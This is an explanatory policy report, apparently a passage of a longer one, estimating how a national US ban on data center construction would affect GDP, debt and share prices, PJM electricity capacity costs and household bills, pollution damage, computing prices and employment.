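The best-known figure on AI and growth does not include this adjustment. In September 2025, Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year, although it was only 4 percent of GDP. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent without this investment. That headline and later lobbying material attributed the whole contribution to data centers, but Furman's categories also include ordinary business software and office computers.

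The 92 percent was also high because the rest of the economy was barely growing. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An equally large contribution from AI would have been a much smaller share of that growth. Furman himself warned against concluding that the economy would have stalled without the AI boom. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and the extra growth elsewhere might have offset very roughly half of the loss.

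Federal Reserve staff have tried to correct for imports. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up the contributions to growth from software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Since some imported computers go to consumers, they count only a portion of that trade, which they estimate from the mix of goods the country imports:

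portion counted = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

According to one estimate, AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters. The estimate is approximate, partly because it counts power equipment for factories as AI spending and leaves out communications equipment.

CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) cited this note for a figure of 20 percent of GDP, but the note contains no such figure. The figure could not be right, because 20 percent of GDP would be more than $6 trillion a year, and all private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion. CBS may have confused GDP with investment. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an economist at the Minneapolis Fed says that the five largest builders of AI data centers could soon account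 for about 20 percent of private investment.

### A worked example

Suppose a ban stopped 10 GW of construction a year. Spending would fall by $410 billion, of which about $280 billion would have gone to equipment and $130 billion to buildings and power. If imports supplied 80 percent of the equipment, then:

direct loss = $410 billion − (80% × $280 billion) ≈ $186 billion

That is about 0.6 percent of a $31.4 trillion economy. The result depends heavily on the share of spending that stays in the United States:

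| Assumptions for the same 10 GW | Share spent on US production | Direct loss | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds equipment, 80% imported | 45% | $186 billion | 0.6% |
| Same, with 70% imported | 52% | $214 billion | 0.7% |
| Same, with 90% imported | 39% | $158 billion | 0.5% |
| Furman's overall import share of 75% | 25% | $103 billion | 0.3% |
| CCIA's equipment share of 78%, 80% imported | 38% | $154 billion | 0.5% |
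| CCIA's estimate including US chip design | 65% | $267 billion | 0.8% |

The 70 and 90 percent figures are the ends of a World Trade Organization range. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, includes both figures and the last two sets of assumptions.

CCIA gets the highest figure by counting the money that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad. Part of the price of a server from Taiwan goes to Nvidia, whose gross margin in fiscal 2025 was 75 percent. Nvidia would lose more of that income under the moratorium bill than under a ban on construction alone, because the bill's export ban would stop it from selling the same chips to data centers in other countries.

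The export ban would also reduce GDP directly. By the rough estimate given earlier, it would put $85 billion to $130 billion of Nvidia's annual sales at risk. At a 75 percent margin, losing those sales would reduce Nvidia's gross profit by about $64 billion to $98 billion a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP. That is probably an upper estimate of the effect on American output, because Nvidia also has staff and suppliers abroad.

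The estimated loss depends as much on the amount of construction as on the import share. Finishing 183 GW between 2025 and 2032 would require building about 23 GW a year. Under the first set of assumptions, stopping all of that construction would raise the direct loss to about $425 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP. If companies would otherwise have built only half as much, as Greenstein thinks plausible, the loss would be about 0.7 percent of GDP.

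All these percentages describe the level of GDP. If a ban removed 0.6 percent of GDP in its first year, growth that year would be about 0.6 percentage points lower. Growth could then return to normal, but the economy would still be 0.6 percent smaller than it would have been without the ban. The gap would widen only if companies would otherwise have kept increasing their investment.

### Interest rates and other investment

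The example assumes that the workers and money leaving data center construction would not be used elsewhere. Some probably would be, because other kinds of building have shrunk during the boom. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Over the past year, cost-adjusted construction spending fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent each for offices and warehouses.

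Data centers explain only part of this decline. Horwich finds that they raise the cost of construction materials and may attract money that would otherwise go into housing. But interest rates were already high because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and high rates discourage all kinds of building. A ban would make electricians, steel and credit easier for other builders to get, but it would not create demand for new offices.

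The Federal Reserve would probably also respond to a ban. Furman describes an economy already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above its target. Under those conditions, extra spending on AI leads the Fed to keep interest rates higher. If a ban removed that spending, the Fed could cut rates, or raise them by less, and home buyers and other borrowers would spend more.

These adjustments would take time. A crew that wires data centers in Virginia cannot start building houses in Ohio the next week, and in Furman's simulations the Fed changes rates gradually. The economy would therefore probably bear most of the direct loss in the first year and recover some of it later.

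### Unfinished sites and debt

GDP measures current production, so it would not record the value developers lost on buildings they could not finish. That loss could be large. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper cites an estimate that 36 GW of US data center capacity was under construction. At $13 billion per GW for buildings and power, those sites would cost about $470 billion, excluding chips. If developers had spent half of that when a ban took effect, they would have put about $230 billion into unfinished sites. They could recover part of it by converting the buildings, or by completing them if Congress later ended the ban.

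Borrowed money pays for much of this construction. Five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. That would be the first time the companies' investment exceeded the cash their businesses generate. The companies also increasingly rent data centers from developers, who borrow against the expected rent.

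Debt is concentrated in the assets a ban would strand. Hyperscalers pay for most computing equipment with their own money, while loans typically cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure, according to the March draft. If a ban stopped construction at a site and the tenant canceled its lease, the lender would be left with an unfinished building and no rent to repay the loan.

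Losses could reach investors who do not know how exposed they are. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become major lenders to data centers, and other investors hold securities backed by data center rents. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged in January that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks the effects of fragile financing are much harder to assess than those of lower investment or lower share prices.

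Unlike an ordinary downturn, a ban would stop every unfinished project on the same day, including those with a tenant and sound finances. But owners of finished data centers could charge more for scarce space, as they did in Singapore, and the loans on those buildings would become safer.

### Share prices

Share prices affect the wider economy because people spend more when their investments rise in value. The Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay estimates that households spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth, according to Horwich. At that rate, a ban that reduced share values by $5 trillion would cut consumer spending by about $150 billion a year, or nearly 0.5 percent of GDP before subtracting imported consumer goods.

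Furman calculates that seven companies linked to the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. The investment boom raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, and the stock gains added roughly the same amount, for a total of about 0.6 percent.

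Investors have already reacted to the possibility of restrictions. On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall partly to fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. Investors were also worried about how companies would finance AI and whether it would pay off, so the drop is not a measure of a ban's cost. A ban's effect on share prices would also depend on how soon investors expected Congress to end it.

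### Estimates of an AI pullback

No published model appears to estimate how the national ban would affect GDP. The closest estimates are of what would happen if the boom ended for other reasons, or if a policy stopped only some of the construction.

Furman's analysis is the most detailed. It uses FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. Because the model is nearly symmetric, ending the boom and erasing the AI stock gains would roughly reverse the 0.6 percent increase in GDP. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. Furman cautions that the result comes from a single model, and the simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

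Capital Economics reaches a similar conclusion. Neil Shearing, its chief economist, estimates that an AI pullback would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points and would do more damage to Taiwan and South Korea, which make the equipment. Stephen Brown, who leads its North American analysis, expects no recession as long as demand for AI services holds up.

The federal moratorium would probably reduce growth more in its first year than the pullback Capital Economics considers. Brown expects that pullback to have a mild effect partly because developers would complete the projects they have begun, which would spread the slowdown over several years. The bill would prevent them from doing so. Brown's other reason, that a high share of the hardware is imported, would apply equally to a ban. Brown lists restrictions on data centers as a separate risk to investment.

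CCIA's estimate concerns a tax on construction. The group represents technology companies that would have to pay it, and published the figures to argue against a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers for data centers. By its calculation, the tariff would add 15.6 percent to construction costs:

added cost = 78% equipment × 80% imported × 25% tariff = 15.6%

CCIA assumes that companies would then cancel, delay or move abroad about 20 percent of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030. That average combines 10 percent for hyperscalers, 40 percent for developers that depend on borrowing, and 20 percent for the rest. The loss would be $450 billion over five years, or $90 billion a year, equal to 0.29 percent of GDP.

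The estimate depends on two debatable assumptions. CCIA gives reasons for its three cancellation rates but does not derive them from past tax increases. It also multiplies the direct loss by 1.7 to include effects on suppliers and on workers' spending. Such multipliers make most sense when many people are out of work, because in an economy near full employment much of the lost activity would move elsewhere. Applying CCIA's method to the 10 GW example would give a loss of about $450 billion a year, or 1.4 percent of GDP, more than twice the example's direct loss.

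### Lost productivity

The largest cost of a long ban could be the growth that AI would have made possible. Little of that growth was visible by mid-2026. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on overall productivity had been small, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. Businesses took decades to reorganize around electricity and computers, so a slow start is only weak evidence against large effects from AI.

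*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much economic growth would justify what companies are investing. The estimates of extra GDP growth by 2030 range from 5 to 58 percentage points in total. Such a wide range shows that the eventual gains are very uncertain, and companies may be investing too much.

A ban would prevent only part of any economic growth AI could bring, because existing data centers would keep running. Their output could also keep improving. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. But AI companies find those improvements by running many experiments on the same chips that serve their customers, so a shortage of computing capacity could slow the improvements.

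Losing even a small share of AI's potential productivity gains could reduce GDP more than the lost construction would. If AI would have added 5 percent to GDP by 2030, the bottom of Wachter and Wachter's range, and a ban prevented a fifth of that, the economy would be about 1 percent smaller in 2030. The direct loss from reduced construction in the 10 GW example was 0.6 percent. Lower interest rates would offset some of that direct loss, but they could do much less to replace lost productivity.

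## Effects on electricity bills, pollution and the price of computing

A national ban would ease pressure on electricity prices and prevent some pollution, but it would make computing more expensive. Computing prices would probably rise even before the ban took effect, while many households would wait years for relief on their electricity bills.

### How a data center raises other customers' bills

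A data center can raise other people's bills even if it pays its own in full, because it can make power plants scarce. Demand for electricity peaks in a few hours of the year, usually on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, and a grid needs enough plants to meet it. Some regional grid operators therefore hold auctions in which plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. This availability is called capacity, and owners are paid for it in addition to the electricity they generate. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every successful bidder the price of the most expensive offer it accepts.

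Suppose a grid needs 100 GW of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt per day. New data centers add 5 GW, and to find the extra capacity the operator has to accept offers of up to $300:

cost before = 100,000 MW × $100 × 365 days = $3.65 billion

cost after = 105,000 MW × $300 × 365 days ≈ $11.5 billion

The data centers would pay only about $0.5 billion of the new total. Everyone else would pay about $11 billion, three times as much as before, for the same capacity.

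Data centers can also raise bills by adding to the cost of the grid. Utilities recover what they spend on power lines and substations through rates that regulators approve, which spread much of that cost across all customers. If a utility builds a line for a data center that never opens, other customers may have to pay for it.

### The PJM auctions

The best evidence on scarcity comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and New Jersey. The cost of its capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year.

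The common claim that data centers caused nearly two-thirds of that rise is about right. Forecast data centers alone raised the auction's cost by 115 percent, or about $7.7 billion, which is about 62 percent of the $12.5 billion rise. This figure is easy to confuse with data centers' 63 percent share of the total cost, which includes data centers that were already running the year before. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated what the auction would have cost without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to existing and forecast data centers, according to RTO Insider.

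Prices have stayed high since then. The table combines the monitor's estimates with clearing prices from *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026).

| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Total cost (billions) | Due to data centers (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 | No estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 | $9.3 (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 | $7.3 (45%) |
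| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 | $6.5 (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 | $6.3 (38%) |

In the latest auction, in July 2026, the price reached a cap that PJM had set in coordination with its states' governors and federal regulators. Even at that price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard, according to PJM (2026).

The share of the cost due to data centers fell from 63 to 38 percent, although data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7.9 GW to 21.5 GW, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The price cap probably explains much of the decline, because once the price reaches the cap, extra demand makes the shortage worse but can't raise the price further. Modo Energy, an analytics firm, reports that in PJM's simulation without the cap, the price was $555 and the total cost was $29.7 billion.

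Capacity is only one part of an electricity bill. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics attributed $11.11 of that to data centers. The $11.11 excludes any effect of data centers on energy or transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). If utilities passed it on evenly, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 a month for it.

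The total wholesale cost was 50 percent higher than a year earlier. Energy prices accounted for about 60 percent of that increase and capacity for about a third. In January, energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its level in the spring. Data centers also raise energy prices, but so do fuel costs and cold weather, which a ban would not change.

Some analysts put most of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimates that errors in it cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This is compatible with the monitor's findings, because the monitor estimated what the same auctions would have cost without data centers, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of mistakes in how PJM runs them.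 If PJM bought too much capacity, data centers would have made that mistake more expensive, because they had already made capacity scarce. The two estimates probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

### When a data center lowers bills

A large new customer can also reduce what others pay, because much of a utility's cost stays the same however much electricity it sells:

average grid charge = fixed costs ÷ electricity sold

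Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A data center that draws 200 MW around the clock would buy another 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year. If the existing grid could handle the load, the average charge would fall to about $85. If the utility had to spend another $300 million a year on new equipment, the charge would rise to about $111. Other customers gain as long as serving the data center adds less than $175 million a year to the utility's fixed costs.

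Until recently, the favorable case seems to have been common. The Congressional Research Service report *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) describes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of electricity prices from 2019 to 2025. Prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, though they rose or stayed the same in some. Nationally, the main cause of price increases was utilities' spending on their grids, mostly to replace aging equipment and protect against disasters.

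That pattern doesn't prove that data centers lowered prices, because developers look for places with cheap, plentiful power. The study also ends just as PJM's price increases began to reach customers. Spreading fixed costs works best on a grid with spare capacity, which PJM no longer has.

Lawson and colleagues cite modeling led by North Carolina State University, which projects that data centers and cryptocurrency mines will raise average US electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent, and by as much as 57 percent in some regions. Modeling led by Carnegie Mellon University projects that they will raise the average cost of generating electricity by 8 percent by 2030. The federal moratorium bill would prevent only part of these increases, because the projections include cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers that the bill might not cover.

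### What a ban would change, and when

A ban would reduce future demand for electricity but not existing demand. That demand could even grow as customers moved into half-empty data centers, as happened in Ireland.

In PJM, the benefit could still be large because most of the data center costs that customers are paying come from sites that do not exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for unbuilt sites, according to Utility Dive. The forecast behind the July 2026 auction included up to 16.4 GW of data center demand beyond what was already in PJM's records of past use. Removing half of that would more than cover the 6.8 GW shortfall, so the price would probably drop below the cap. PJM's price floor would keep it above its 2024 level in the next auction.

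Customers would have to wait for lower prices because PJM buys capacity in advance. The July 2026 auction set the price through May 2029, and PJM scheduled the auction for the following year for December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone the December auction until data centers were removed from the forecast. If PJM kept to its schedule and existing forecast, a ban passed in 2027 would not affect the main auction price until June 2030. Customers might get some money back sooner, because PJM also holds smaller follow-up auctions in which it can sell capacity it no longer needs.

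Local opposition may lower the forecast even without a national ban. In August 2026, Maryland's ratepayer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, wrote to PJM asking it to prevent excessive prices in the next auction (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). The office cited PJM's plans to vet large projects more strictly and the "adverse and worsening climate" for local approval of data centers.

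A ban would not add power plants either. New and upgraded capacity in PJM's auctions fell from 2,668 MW to 774 MW to 525 MW over three auctions, according to Power Magazine. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* finds that investors are reluctant to build partly because they do not know how much data center demand there will be. PJM planned a special purchase of extra supply for the fall of 2026 but postponed it after federal regulators approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). A ban would give investors even less reason to build, because it would lower the price of capacity. If Congress later ended the ban, the shortage could return as soon as developers finished new data centers.

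A ban would raise electricity bills in some places. A utility that had already built a power plant or a line for a half-finished AI campus would still have to recover the cost, with one fewer large customer to share it. The risk is greatest where the developer has not signed a contract to pay for the equipment whatever happens. Laws that make data centers cover their own grid costs address the same problem without stopping construction.

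### Air pollution and carbon dioxide

The pollution from data centers' electricity does about $25 billion of damage a year, according to Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*. Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon, began with about 2,800 data centers that were operating in the third quarter of 2025 and estimated each one's consumption:

electricity used = power of computing equipment × overhead for cooling and other systems × 8,760 hours × 55%

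Muller assumes that each site uses 55 percent of its capacity on average, which brings total consumption to 251 million megawatt-hours, or 5 to 6 percent of US electricity generation. Muller multiplies each site's consumption by the average emissions per megawatt-hour in its part of the grid, then uses an air quality model to estimate how much fine particle pollution those emissions add in each county and how many people die early as a result. Muller values each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190 and each early death at about $10 million, a standard figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives.

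Climate damage makes up $20 billion of the $24.6 billion total, and air pollution the other $4.6 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on the value of a ton of carbon dioxide. At $190 a ton, $20 billion of damage corresponds to about 105 million tons. At an earlier government value of $50 a ton:

total damage = (105 million tons × $50) + $4.6 billion ≈ $9.9 billion

This is the bottom of Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion. The top is based on data centers using 75 percent of their capacity instead of 55 percent. A stronger link between particles and deaths would put the total at $30.7 billion.

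Data centers in Virginia and Texas cause 30 percent of the damage, though much of the harm occurs elsewhere because particles drift across state lines and carbon dioxide affects the whole world. Cryptocurrency mines, which Muller counts as data centers, cause about a quarter of the total damage.

Planned data centers would use another 210 million megawatt-hours a year and raise the damage by up to 85 percent, or about $21 billion. Under Muller's main assumptions, that is roughly the most a ban could prevent, since developers will never build some of those sites and the federal bill would not cover others. But using the average emissions rate may understate the benefit, because when demand falls, grid operators usually cut output from gas and coal plants rather than from nuclear plants and wind farms. Muller's method also omits exhaust from the gas turbines that some developers install at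 their sites.

Muller compares the damage with what AI might add to the economy. He assumes that AI accounts for 15 percent of data centers' energy use, and so for about $3.7 billion of the damage. That $3.7 billion would equal 2.4 percent of the gain if AI raised GDP by 0.5 percent, and about 12 percent if AI raised GDP by 0.1 percent.

The 15 percent share is probably far too low for new sites, because developers are building many of them for AI. If AI used all the electricity at planned data centers and 15 percent at existing ones, it would cause about $24.5 billion in damage a year. A 0.5 percent rise in GDP would still be worth more than six times as much.

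A ban would leave existing data centers running, so the relevant comparison is between the damage and the gains from new ones. The $21 billion of annual damage from planned sites equals about 0.07 percent of GDP. If those sites would raise GDP by more than that, a ban would cost more in lost output than it saved in pollution damage. Even modest effects of AI on productivity would probably make the gain that large. However, the people who breathe the extra particles may receive little of it.

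### Why computing would cost more

Under a ban, the number of chips in operation in the United States would stay roughly fixed while demand kept growing. Chip owners would then raise prices until enough customers cut back or stopped buying.

Rental prices were already rising in early 2026. In January, Amazon's cloud division raised the hourly price of reserving a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips by 15 percent, from $34.61 to $39.80 (about $5 per chip). Cloud companies had tended to cut a chip's rental price as it aged.

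How far prices would rise under a ban depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent increase in price reduces the amount customers want by about 1 percent. If supply is fixed and elasticity is constant:

new price = old price × (new demand ÷ old demand)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Here demand means the amount customers would want at the old price. If it grew by 50 percent and the elasticity were 1, a chip that rented for $5 an hour would go up to $7.50. Other assumptions give quite different results:

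| Elasticity | Price after demand grows 50% | Price after demand doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $11.25 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $6.12 | $7.07 |

The elasticities are illustrative. A bank that relies on AI to detect fraud would probably pay much more before cutting back, while a hobbyist making videos might stop after a small price increase. Demand could easily grow by 50 percent within a year, given that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

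Most people who use AI pay for answers rather than renting chips by the hour. If better algorithms let each chip produce three times as many answers, an answer would cost half as much as before, even if the chip rented for $7.50 an hour. A ban might therefore slow the fall in the price of using AI without reversing it. Replacing failed chips with faster ones could also add some capacity, if courts allowed it.

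### Who would gain and who would lose access

Owners of finished data centers would collect the higher rents without having to build anything. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a 100 MW site holds 50,000 chips. If all of them were rented year-round and the price rose from $5 to $7.50 an hour, the owner would earn an extra $1.1 billion a year:

50,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $1.1 billion

The owner's costs would hardly change. If an owner had already leased its chips at a fixed price, the tenant would get the benefit until the lease expired.

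Hyperscalers would be among the companies that gain the most because they own many of the finished sites, although they would also lose money on unfinished ones. Until Congress passed a law making AI companies share their wealth with the public, as the federal bill's sponsors want, the ban would increase the profits of companies that already own data centers. It would also protect them from new competitors, which could not build their own.

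Startups, universities and small firms would be the most likely to lose access, because they usually rent chips for short periods. A cloud company would probably serve its own AI projects and its largest customers first. If these used 90 percent of its chips and then needed 5 percent more, while its total capacity stayed the same, the share left for everyone else would fall by nearly half, from 10 percent to 5.5 percent.

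A university with a $100,000 grant could rent a chip for 20,000 hours at $5 an hour, but only about 13,300 hours at $7.50. It could not easily avoid the higher price by building its own computing center, because the federal bill, unlike New York's order, has no exemption for research. Some researchers could use smaller models or older chips, or rent computing power abroad. Startups that train large models would have fewer alternatives, and some might have to sell themselves to a company with its own data centers or give it a large stake in exchange for computing time.

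## Effects on employment

So far, AI seems to have made it harder for some young people to get hired without noticeably reducing overall employment. A national ban would gradually slow further automation but immediately put many construction workers out of work.

The employment argument for a ban is that more computing capacity makes AI cheaper and more capable, so firms use it for work they now pay people to do, and workers lose jobs faster than they find new ones. Slowing the growth of capacity would give Congress time to protect workers, and the federal moratorium bill makes such protection a condition for ending the ban. The argument fails if AI mostly makes workers more productive and firms hire more of them, or if Congress does not use the time to protect workers.

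### What the executives' forecasts are worth

The bill supports this argument mainly with forecasts by executives and does not cite any study of employment. Besides Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, it quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, expects AI to eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade, and Musk expects AI and robots to replace all jobs.

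People who run AI companies see new models before the public does, so their views on what AI will soon be able to do deserve some weight. They know much less about how quickly banks or hospitals will reorganize their work. They also have a commercial interest in predicting that AI will do most office work, since that would mean a huge market for their products. Farley does not sell AI models, but his experience is mainly in one industry.

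Other executives disagree. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense," and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected more displacement by now than has occurred, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Huang has an interest too, since fear of job losses could lead to limits on chip sales. The forecasts justify preparing for large job losses, but they don't reliably predict the size or timing. Suleyman's forecast will be easy to check, because the bill quoted it in March 2026 and its 18-month period will end by September 2027.

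### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Software development and customer service are typical exposed occupations.

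Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. It grew about 10 percent in the other three. Had young workers in exposed occupations kept pace, about 19 percent more of the jobs they would now hold would be filled, or in other words:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The shortfall in young workers' employment was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it to help with their own work.

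AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which has a relatively high share of large firms, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the three economists' summary of the paper, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But higher interest rates alone probably don't explain the gap, because it kept widening long after rates peaked.

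In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations are not losing jobs at a faster rate, but they are taking longer to find new ones, which points to slower hiring.

The other study, by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, finds that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

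### Studies that find little change

Fairlie and Wu looked for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when AI use at work may first have been common enough to affect a graduating class. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump from earlier summers or rise significantly relative to either group. Including graduates who wanted a job and were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

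This result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study than stable total employment is, because both studies cover the same age group. Graduates who cannot find work in software may be taking jobs in less exposed occupations, so they do not count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also leave out people who have gone back to school, and the survey reaches too few recent graduates to detect a small increase reliably.

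Broader studies mostly find little effect on the number of jobs. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A research note by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes one study in which sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs through 2024, and another in which early-career hiring fell in exposed industries, though part of that decline may have begun before ChatGPT.

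AI might also lower pay without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that used AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, find changes in employment but little change in base pay. A fall in hiring among the young may not show up in averages for whole occupations, which may explain part of the disagreement.

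Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon conducted through YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of the US workforce would still be about 5 million people. The question about job losses also could not detect reduced hiring, which is the most likely effect of AI on employment.

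### Whether a ban would slow automation

A construction ban would leave existing models available. The hiring gap among young workers appeared while firms were using chips that the federal bill would leave running. Many firms are still adapting their work to the models they have, and they could continue adapting during a ban.

Higher computing prices would discourage some automation, but probably not the most profitable kind. A firm that spends $5,000 a year on AI to do the work of a $60,000-a-year employee would still save $50,000 a year if the price of AI doubled. Such firms could outbid customers who gain less from AI, so a ban might reduce other uses of AI before it protected many jobs.

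A ban would still limit the total amount of work AI could do. A rough estimate of the delay can combine two growth rates given earlier. Each year, computing capacity grows 2.5-fold and better algorithms triple what each chip can do.

growth without a ban ≈ 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year

growth with a fixed number of chips ≈ 3 times a year

AI output would triple in about six and a half months without a ban and in a year with one, so each year of the ban would delay that growth by a little over five months. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips also slowed research on algorithms, and shorter if American firms rented capacity abroad or replaced old chips with faster ones.

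Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to maintain full employment by creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, Irwin and Brown report. He would pay for this with revenue from AI's productivity gains. A ban would give Congress more time to set up such a program but would delay some of the money for it.

### Permanent jobs near data centers

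A data center employs few people once it is running, but it can bring work to nearby businesses. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings study by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places that received any of about 1,500 US data centers with places where developers announced and then canceled 52 projects. Developers prefer counties with cheap land, power and recent growth, so a comparison with ordinary counties would credit data centers with growth that was already under way. Places with canceled projects had also attracted developers, which makes them a fairer comparison.

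Using federal employment data for 2003 to 2024, Bahar and Wright find that data processing employment rose 56 percent over the decade after a county's first large data center opened. Telecommunications employment rose 43 percent, with the gains in counties that had hyperscale sites. Together, these increases amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, while home prices rose 2 to 5 percent. A possible weakness is the comparison group, which is small (52 canceled projects) and may include projects that developers canceled because local conditions were getting worse.

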